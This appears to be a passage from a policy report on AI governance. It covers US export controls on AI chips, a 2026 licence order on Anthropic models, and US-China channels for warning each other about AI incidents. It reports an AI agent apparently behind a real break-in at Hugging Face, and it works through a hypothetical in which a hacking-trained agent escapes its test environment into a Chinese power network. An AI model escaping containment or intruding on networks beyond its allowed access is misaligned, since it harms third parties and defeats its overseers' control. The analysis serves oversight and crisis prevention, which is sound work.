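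The unit would also depend on the US government. American companies could invite it to evaluate their models, as they have invited British evaluators, but the government could use export controls to stop the companies from sharing a model with the unit.

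## Can nonproliferation export controls govern AI chips?

Export controls are the part of the nonproliferation system that governments already use on AI. The United States licenses advanced AI chips through the same office and under the same regulations as the vacuum pumps and machine tools that a secret bomb programme might buy. This required no new treaty or agency. But governments designed these controls to keep specialised goods from a small number of buyers, while Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, sells millions of chips.

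### How a control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, publishes a list of goods, software and technology that have both civil and military uses. Most entries include a technical threshold, so export controls cover machine tools precise enough to make centrifuge parts but not less precise ones.

The main threshold for AI chips is based on total processing performance (TPP), the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. It performs half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, but its TPP is nearly the same, so a designer can't avoid the limit by quoting performance in a different format.

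If the list and the destination together require a licence, the exporter applies for one. BIS normally shares the application with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which gives the government's nuclear weapons experts a chance to object. Officials can refuse the sale or attach conditions, such as a ban on resale.

No list can name everything a weapons programme might use, so in the early 1990s the United States added catch-all rules. Under these rules, even an unlisted item needs a licence if the exporter knows the buyer wants it for, say, a nuclear weapon. BIS also keeps a public "Entity List" of suspect foreign organisations. It can also tell a company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of sale.

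After delivery, officers sometimes visit the buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be. BIS made about 1,500 of these checks in 2023, when it received nearly 40,000 licence applications. Deliberate violators can go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies can face large fines. Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for selling hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei.

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

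The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. It met in Paris, operated without a treaty and eventually had 17 members, most of them in NATO. Members agreed on lists of controlled goods, and any member could veto another's sale of a listed item.

The veto depended on exporters telling the truth. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet navy machine tools and control equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. The companies had described the products to their governments as simpler models. The allies found out only years later, when an employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it.

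The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The Soviet Union helped write the group's first guidelines, because Moscow and Washington both wanted to limit the number of nuclear powers. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the suppliers added a list of dual-use goods. They also agreed to sell reactors and nuclear fuel only to states that put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, with an exception for the recognised nuclear powers. Buyers could therefore gain access to reactors and fuel by accepting inspections, an exchange CoCom had never offered the Soviet Union.

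CoCom closed in March 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996 with Russia as a founding member. Wassenaar's members, now 42, agree on the control lists by consensus, but each decides its own licences and none can veto another's sale. Consensus worked well enough for routine updates until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia has since blocked most new entries, and it would probably not agree to tighter controls on chips that its own arms industry is trying to obtain.

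Wassenaar would have been a poor fit for the chip controls even without Russia as a member, because its lists target no particular country and Washington wanted to restrict China. In 2024 several members, including Britain, France, Japan and the United States, adopted matching national controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking technology without waiting for Wassenaar. Chip controls now depend on a few allies that make the relevant goods, much as CoCom did, but unlike CoCom's members, these allies have no permanent committee and no veto over one another.

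### When ordinary computers caught up

The US government has controlled exports of computing power before. In the 1990s BIS and its predecessor rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence to export those above a limit that depended on the buyer. The limits below applied to about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Each date except the first is when the president announced the limit.

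| Date | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit for military buyers rose 95-fold in six years, doubling about every eleven months. Officials had little choice but to raise the limits, because the old ones had begun to cover office equipment. In 1999, for example, Apple's new desktop computer exceeded the military limit.

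Checks after delivery went no better. In 1996 and 1997 American companies sold computers without licences to the laboratories that design Russia's nuclear weapons, and IBM's Russian subsidiary later paid $8.5 million in penalties. Congress responded by ordering officials to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS that went to one of the 50 countries. Exporters shipped about 390 in the first year, but officials had visited only about 100 of them by the end of that year. Most of the rest were in China, which seldom allowed visits.

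Buyers could also connect many small computers to do the work of a large one. In 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with a measure better suited to machines built from thousands of processors, but it has had to raise the limit under that measure repeatedly too.

The computer controls may have done little for nonproliferation. The United States had designed its existing warheads on computers slower than the ones it was now trying to deny to others, so a country could design a basic bomb without a computer above the limit. Controls are better suited to frontier AI, because a developer limited to older computing power can match older models, but its rivals will meanwhile have trained a better one. The supply of chips is also more concentrated. In the 1990s several companies made fast processors and shops sold them to anyone, whereas one Taiwanese company, TSMC, now makes nearly all of the most advanced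 AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply.

### The chip controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first of the current controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced computing chips, the computers that contain them, and certain chipmaking equipment, according to the bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). A chip needed a licence for China if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second.

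Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing power as its A100 but a slower connection. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test for connection speed and added one for performance per unit of chip area. The revised limit covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card with a TPP of about 5,300, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China. It also designed the H20, which fell just under the new limits but had plenty of fast memory, making it good at running trained models. When a threshold is published, companies can design the fastest chip it allows.

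American controls on chipmaking equipment would have achieved little if Chinese factories could have bought similar machines elsewhere. After several months of talks, Japan began to require licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same that September for some of ASML's older machines. The Dutch government had never let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China. Neither country's new rules singled out China, but they were widely understood to be aimed at it.

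Under its "foreign direct product" rules, Washington claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology, which lets it control a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added two more of these rules, along with controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). In January 2025, shortly after TSMC discovered that chips it had made for another customer had ended up in Huawei's AI processors, BIS told chip factories to check their customers more carefully (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025).

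In January 2025 the departing Biden administration tried to extend the system to the whole world. Its AI diffusion rule would have sorted countries into tiers, capped chip sales to most of them and required licences to export the weights of certain advanced models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, when it also removed model weights from the control list.

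Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. BIS now says its rules have prohibited this since 2023, a claim that surprised many of the companies involved.

The November 2026 rule targets the rental business. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. That is about 750 H100s, according to a calculation relayed in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the roughly 40 countries where the chips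 themselves need a licence, though shipments to American companies there are largely exempt.

This limit is very strict. The H100 is about as fast as the slower chip in the earlier inspection example, where 32,000 chips took 90 days to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. With 750 chips, the same run would take more than ten years. BIS counts data centres that work as one system together, so a Chinese developer can't easily get around the limit by renting 700 chips in each of fifty places. But the limit will become outdated, as the MTOPS limits did. If chips become five times as fast, 150 of them will reach it, and unless BIS raises the limit, it will be reviewing licences for data centres of no strategic interest.

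The rule also moves much of the checking from BIS to companies. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a foreign data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, the exporter counts as knowing that something is wrong. The old catch-all rules worked similarly, but a vacuum pump exporter usually had to check one buyer, while a data centre may have thousands of customers, some of whom resell to others.

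### The H200 licences

BIS loosened its rules for some chips that Chinese companies wanted to buy while it was tightening its rules for rented chips. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell Chinese companies the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. The 2022 limit was 4,800, so the most powerful chip a Chinese company could hope to buy became more than four times as powerful in just over three years. The change resembles those of the 1990s, although the H200 was not found in ordinary offices and the change followed months of lobbying by Nvidia.

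Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists several conditions that exporters had to meet. Sales to China could not exceed half the number of chips shipped to American customers or reduce the supply available to them. An American laboratory had to test the chips, buyers needed screening procedures, and the US government collected a 25% tariff when the chips passed through the country. None of these conditions dealt with how safely the buyers would develop AI.

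By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved licences for 879,868 H200s and similar chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD, about a quarter of the number the companies had asked for, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). If all had arrived, they could have carried out 27 of the 90-day training runs in the inspection example at once. Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports that Tencent received permission to buy 150,000, although the Pentagon had put it on a list of companies linked to China's military in January 2025.

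Most of the chips do not seem to have reached their buyers. Deliveries were still negligible in July (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). Sales then picked up, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. But around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them in. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments, without explaining why (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

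### Smuggling, and the people who look for it

Nobody has counted the chips smuggled into China. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers took in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. They combined indirect evidence, including press reports of individual deals, so the wide range is probably more informative than the central estimate. Even the low end of the range equals the number of chips missing in the inspection example.

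In July 2025 the *Financial Times* used a narrower method, examining dozens of sales contracts and company filings and speaking to people involved in the trade. It concluded that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. The figure is a minimum because the reporters could count only the deals they had found. Prosecutors need still better evidence, and their totals are lower. In December 2025 the US Justice Department revealed a case against a network it accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s.

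Even if smugglers did take 140,000 chips to China in 2024, BIS approved more than six times as many for Chinese buyers in the first months of 2026. Licensing decisions can therefore matter far more than enforcement.

Enforcement is still thin. BIS has only several hundred employees for all the goods on its lists. In 2025 it had about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. It has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, according to S&P Global (2026). More money would not fix everything. As of July, BIS had added no names to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, and adding a name mostly takes a decision rather than money. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule on remote access (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues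 Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). WilmerHale's lawyers take that unusual statement as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

Some of the checking might not need officers. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of confirming where they are. One method is for a trusted server to send the chip a message and time its reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds came from no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip between them takes at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem nearer.

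The method fails if someone can copy the secret key out of the chip, and it would not show who was renting the chip from abroad. Still, it would help a lone officer in Singapore decide which warehouses to visit, and an inspectorate could use the same replies to count chips. Nvidia said in late 2025 that it had built optional location software for customers, but smugglers are unlikely to install it.

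Countries that import chips could gather some of the information themselves. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. That would be a first step towards declarations like those that nuclear safeguards depend on.

### The order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to AI models. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could access the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The head of BIS, Jeffrey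 Kessler, later answered questions about the order in Congress, which confirms that it existed.

Anthropic turned the models off for Americans, although the order did not tell it to. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company did so because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. News agencies reported that both models were offline by about midnight.

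On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke these commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

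The technical reason for the order is less clear than the chronology. A US company had told senior officials that researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and use its hacking abilities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen found only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government published no evaluation. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), dated 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked for an evaluation and whether officials had held other models to the same standard.

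Kessler testified in July that the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risk. He said assessing that risk was the job of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, not BIS. The State, Defense and Energy Departments would have reviewed an ordinary licence application, but they had no formal role in the order because "is informed" letters don't require their approval. The existing export control system therefore supplied the legal power and the penalties, but the knowledge of AI had to come from the testing centre, which was new and poorly funded.

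It is also uncertain whether the old law reaches that far. The letter cited a provision on emerging technology and another on items that might help foreign military intelligence. The second names countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners from everywhere. A more basic problem is that users only send questions and get answers over the internet, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which BIS would not need if it already had that authority.

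The government's best reply is probably that people can train a copy of a model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. People can sometimes recover the source code from it, yet the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. Such cases are hard to win because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review. The November rule on rented chips depends on a similarly broad reading of the law, so a ruling against the government in either area could weaken its position in both.

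The letter still changed how companies see the voluntary testing system. When asked what would make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". This gives the government considerable power to get developers to submit to testing, and it required no new legislation. But it works only on companies within reach of American law, and only on models whose developers have not released the weights.

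### Nonproliferation or trade policy?

Supporters of chip controls argue that the controls slow rivals and give Washington something to bargain with. There is reasonable evidence that they slow Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Nvidia and AMD asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips, which also suggests that Chinese companies wanted far more than they had. But American companies were ahead before the controls began, so the size of their lead doesn't show how much the controls added.

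Critics mainly worry that a ban gives Chinese buyers a reason to use Huawei's chips even where these are worse, and that Huawei can spend the revenue on improving them. China's response to Nvidia's H200 seems to support this. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reported that China had largely refused to take delivery by the time the US government was willing to allow sales. However, China had been trying to replace foreign chips since at least 2015, well before the controls. The controls probably sped up a policy that China would have followed anyway, but they also make that policy harder to carry out by withholding foreign equipment.

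Export controls on nuclear goods did not stop every determined state. Pakistan built its bomb largely by buying parts that fell just outside the control lists. The controls did give other governments time, but that helps only if someone uses it. If chip controls give the United States a two-year lead over China and it spends those years racing to build more advanced AI, the world is not obviously safer, though Americans may prefer the result.

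The purpose of the controls may also no longer be nonproliferation. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the 2022 and 2023 rules as a way to restrict China's access to chips critical for military advantage. But in August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China, and the H200 arrangement replaced that share with a tariff. Neither payment reduces any danger the chips pose. Kessler defended the H200 policy partly on commercial grounds, saying that sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Three unnamed people told *The Information* that he had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster (The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

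The Nuclear Suppliers Group offers supply in return for inspection, which chip controls mostly do not. A government that wants American chips could agree to declare its data centres, admit inspectors and report large training runs. The United Arab Emirates might be a candidate because, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November rule requires licences for chips going there but exempts transactions that involve only approved organisations. These approvals are currently meant to keep chips from China, but they could also include safety conditions.

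China is much less likely to accept such terms, because it sees the controls as an attempt to hold it back. After the November rule, its commerce ministry promised countermeasures. The offer would also lose value as China's own chips improved, so if Washington wants to trade chips for inspections, it would do better to try soon.

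## Do crisis hotlines carry over to AI incidents?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, though they are still a long way from inspecting each other's data centres. The channel requires much less of them than chip counting would, because a government can send a warning without limiting its own AI or opening a laboratory to inspectors. Governments also have more than sixty years' experience with crisis channels, and two governments once used a nuclear link to deal with hacking.

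### How governments warn each other

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a 3,000-word message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offering terms. The two governments agreed to set up a direct link in June 1963, and it was working by the end of August.

The hotline was a teleprinter circuit, not the red telephone seen in films. Each leader wrote in his own language and the other side translated. The designers preferred text because a leader talking through an interpreter in a crisis might say something careless. Operators encrypted the messages with random tapes delivered by the embassies, a method that revealed nothing about either country's ordinary codes. American crews sent a test message every even hour and Soviet crews every odd hour, often a passage from a book, so each side knew that someone was on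 duty at the other end.

Moscow and Washington exchanged about twenty messages over the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing, since Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war. A government whose AI agents had broken into a rival's computers would need to send a similar message.

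In September 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for routine messages, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. Duty officers there exchange standard forms around the clock. A 1988 agreement, for example, requires each country to give at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile launch, including the date, launch area and impact area. Under the New START treaty, the two countries sent each other more than 25,000 notifications between 2011 and early 2023, about five or six a day. Most reported ordinary events, such as a bomber moving to another base, but the daily exchange kept the officers in practice.

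A notification helps only if it reaches the people who need it. Norway notified Russia before launching a research rocket in January 1995, but the news never reached the Russian radar crews. The crews thought the rocket might be an American missile, and President Yeltsin's aides brought him the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike.

The International Health Regulations, which took their present form in 2005, deal with a harder problem than missile launches, because nobody schedules an epidemic. Each country must have a "national focal point", an office that the WHO can reach at any hour. Officials have 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent health event, and they do so by asking four questions:

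1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours. For four diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza, a country must report even a single case without applying this test. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports by asking the government concerned to confirm them. The government then has 24 hours to give at least a first reply.

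| | Hotline | Risk reduction centres | Health regulations | 2026 AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | National leaders | Duty officers | National focal point | Not announced |
| Reason to send | A leader's judgement | Events listed in agreements | Two of four questions, or a listed disease | An "incident", not defined |
| Deadline | None | Depends on the agreement | 24 hours after assessment | None announced |
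| How the receiver can check | Its own intelligence | Radar, satellites and, under some treaties, inspectors | Other reports, and requests for confirmation | Nothing announced |

### The nuclear link and the 2016 election

On 17 June 2013, Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced that their countries would use the nuclear centres to ask and warn each other about computer incidents that affected national security. This required no new treaty or building. The two countries also connected their technical response teams and set up a secure telephone line between the White House's cybersecurity coordinator and a senior official of Russia's Security Council. Engineers, duty officers and political advisers therefore each had a counterpart to contact.

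On 31 October 2016, eight days before the presidential election, Washington used the nuclear centres' link to warn Moscow about interference, namely malicious activity aimed at state election systems. Lonergan, writing in War on the Rocks (2026), says Obama used the hotline to warn Putin. But according to American press reports from the time, which the White House confirmed, the message went through the nuclear centres.

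The transfer worked in that the staff and equipment were ready and the message arrived. It is much less clear whether the message changed anything. American officials found no sign of tampering with the vote count, but Obama had already warned Putin in person in September, and Russia may never have planned to go further. WikiLeaks kept publishing stolen emails from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman until the eve of the vote. Russia denied interfering, and in December Obama expelled 35 Russian officials.

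The 2016 message was also an accusation, whereas the centres' designers had mainly wanted to prevent misunderstandings. A warning can correct a rival's mistake about what is happening, but it can't do much to stop a rival who is acting on purpose. An AI incident could involve a misunderstanding or a deliberate act, and the people on the receiving end would often not know which.

### When nobody picks up

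China has had a presidential hotline with the United States since 1998 and a defence hotline since 2008, but its officials have often been unavailable when the Americans most wanted to talk. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call for a week. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane, which landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. The American ambassador rang Chinese officials for hours without reaching anyone. In February 2023, just after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart.

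Beijing has also closed channels deliberately. In August 2022, it cancelled several military dialogues after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. It suspended a military hotline too, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays a *South China Morning Post* report. In November 2023, the two countries agreed to restore contact, but they did not use the line much afterwards.

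Better equipment would not remove some obstacles to a crisis line with China. Chinese officials may be unable to speak for their government until party leaders have agreed on a position, which would explain some of the silence. Beijing also treats contact as a favour it can withdraw, and it has worried that a reliable crisis line would encourage American ships and aircraft to operate closer to its coast.

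Crisis calls have sometimes worked. General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, told Congress that he called his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 because intelligence suggested Beijing feared an American attack. Milley assured him that none was coming. China took the call, perhaps because it had as much to gain from it as the United States did.

Governments have been slow to report outbreaks as well. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in southern China in November 2002, but Beijing did not report it to the WHO until February 2003, when there were already 305 cases. The WHO's rules then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so the delay broke no specific duty. SARS was a large part of the reason governments rewrote those rules.

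The new rules did not stop delays either, and the WHO had no way to penalize them. On 31 December 2019 the WHO learned of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan from public sources rather than a Chinese notification. It asked for confirmation on 1 January and got details of the cases on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline. Chinese laboratories had the virus's genetic sequence days before anyone published it on 11 January.

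Because it had the right to use unofficial reports, it at least knew to ask. An AI channel would benefit from a similar right, since a victim may notice an intrusion before the AI's developer does. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced a break-in before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

Governments can suffer for reporting a danger early. South Africa promptly reported the omicron variant of the coronavirus after its scientists identified it in November 2021, and within days dozens of governments had banned flights from southern Africa. The International Health Regulations ask governments not to restrict travel more than necessary, but they did little to protect South Africa. An American official considering whether to tell Beijing about a runaway AI model would probably expect sanctions, bad publicity and questions about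 how the model worked.

### The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but did not hold another under President Biden. A near-accident may have helped revive the subject. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the September talks, retells a CNN story that American special operations analysts used a chatbot that spring to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrote that the ship was taking nuclear weapon parts to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it was completely wrong. CNN had four sources for this, but the Pentagon would not comment and the Chinese foreign ministry said it knew nothing about it.

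CNN published its report on 18 September. Two days later the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York for eight hours, and the agreement on the channel followed later that week. Huxiu suggests a connection, but neither government has confirmed one, and two days is not long to prepare a proposal like this. The boarding was prevented by a person checking the chatbot's work, and it is not obvious that a hotline would have helped. The Americans believed the chatbot's report, so they had no reason to warn Beijing, and asking about the ship would have revealed the operation.

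The two governments also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that the agreement left unclear what each side would tell the other. According to Huxiu, the two sides disagreed over who would decide what counted as a serious threat to national security. China wanted equal treatment and did not want Washington to set the threshold alone. The officials kept some disputes out of the talks. The US trade representative said that chip controls were not on the agenda, and China still took part after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation.

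On 10 November Bessent announced that the dialogue would include sharing model-testing methods and that the channel would carry direct alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain what would happen after an alert. Bessent and He mainly deal with trade and finance, so neither is the obvious person to call in an emergency such as a hacked power grid.

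The American and Chinese armed forces have been working on their own arrangements for crisis communication. A working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, led by Cynthia Karras, a Pentagon official responsible for China policy, and Wang Wei, a Chinese senior colonel. According to UA.News, they discussed further channels and ways to exchange information quickly, but the Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement. The group is preparing a memorandum that the two governments promised in September to finish sooner. In August the American commander in the Pacific and the Chinese commander responsible for the waters around Taiwan met in person for the first time in two years, so contact had begun to recover before the AI agreement.

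Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later in November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the talks included their understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI without explaining what they were or when the two governments would negotiate them.

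Bessent and He were due to lead the dialogue on 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Neither government appears to have published an outcome or confirmed that the meeting took place. The known results of the November exchanges are therefore a spoken understanding about military decisions and a promise of future rules.

### An incident from detection to reply

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, complained to VOA that there are too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or widen a war. In a hypothetical example, an American company is training an AI agent on hacking exercises when the agent gets out of its test environment and into the network of a power company in Guangdong.

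At 2 a.m. on a Tuesday in China, 1 p.m. on Monday in Washington, the power company's engineers notice an intruder reading the settings of its control equipment. By 6 a.m., Chinese investigators have traced the intruder to rented servers in Virginia. The evidence fits an American intelligence agency, a criminal or a runaway AI agent equally well.

Beijing could retaliate, quietly shut the intruder out or ask Washington about it. A useful question would include the server addresses, the times of the activity and the systems affected. But these details would also show the Americans how well China can monitor its own networks, so its security services might prefer a vaguer message. Suppose they agree to share the details, and Beijing sends the message at 8 a.m.

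The message reaches Washington at 7 p.m. on Monday. The duty officer has to find out which customer was renting the servers and ask the intelligence agencies whether the operation is theirs. The agencies may refuse to answer even if it isn't, because if they routinely denied false accusations, their silence about a true one would look like a confession. The company may not know that anything is wrong. OpenAI needed about a week after the July break-in, so it would be optimistic to expect an answer overnight.

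In an optimistic case, the company finds and stops the agent at 1 a.m. in Washington. Lawyers then argue over how much of the company's technology the reply can reveal, and the reply goes out at 4 a.m. That is 5 p.m. in China, fifteen hours after the engineers noticed the intruder. The reply says that an AI agent was responsible and that no government agency directed it. It also says when the company stopped the agent and names three other Chinese networks the agent had entered.

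Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, doubts that Washington or Beijing would know how to assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A denial from Washington would do very little to reassure Beijing, because Washington would certainly deny an intrusion it had not ordered and would probably deny one it had. If Beijing initially thought there was a 50% chance that the attack was deliberate, and expected Washington to deny a deliberate attack 90% of the time, a denial would lower its estimate only to 47%.

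The names of the other three networks are better evidence, because Chinese investigators can check them and a spy agency would not willingly give up undiscovered access. If Washington would supply such a list after 90% of accidents but only 20% of deliberate attacks, the denial and the list together lower Beijing's estimate of the probability that the incident was deliberate to about 17%. That might be enough to prevent retaliation, though an official who distrusted the Americans could suspect that they had left a fourth network off the list.

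Missile notifications are much easier to check than AI warnings. If Russia announces a launch, American satellites and radar can see whether the missile takes off and lands where the notice said. Nobody can observe intent that way, so an AI warning has to include other facts that the receiver can test. Early warnings should also be more convincing than late ones. If the Americans had reported the intrusion before anyone in Guangdong noticed it, Beijing would have had much less reason to suspect a cover story. But a government that thinks its rival may never notice an intrusion has an incentive to keep quiet.

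Most of the fifteen hours were spent finding the right people and information. The message itself could cross the Pacific in seconds. The US government could save time by requiring companies to report such incidents quickly to a federal office. California's frontier AI law gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An intrusion that hurt nobody might not count as a critical incident. The focal points of the health regulations similarly can only pass on what local doctors and laboratories report.

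The health regulations also suggest how the two governments could settle their argument over the threshold. They could agree on a few questions for an AI developer's own government to answer:

- Has the developer lost control of the system?
- Has the system entered a network in the other country?
- Could the other government mistake this for an attack?
- Might copies still be running?

A government that answered yes to two questions about an incident would have to warn the other government within a fixed number of hours. A short list of incidents, such as any intrusion into nuclear command systems, would require a warning automatically. Each government would still make its own judgement, which should suit Beijing, but the other could ask questions and expect at least an acknowledgement.

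Even a good channel could be too slow to limit the damage. An agent can do a great deal in fifteen hours, and the engineers in Guangdong need technical help well before diplomats agree on a text. The 2013 arrangement with Russia dealt with this by connecting the technical response teams directly. A similar link with China would let engineers exchange server addresses within minutes, while diplomats discussed intent through the slower channel.

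### What confidence-building can and can't do

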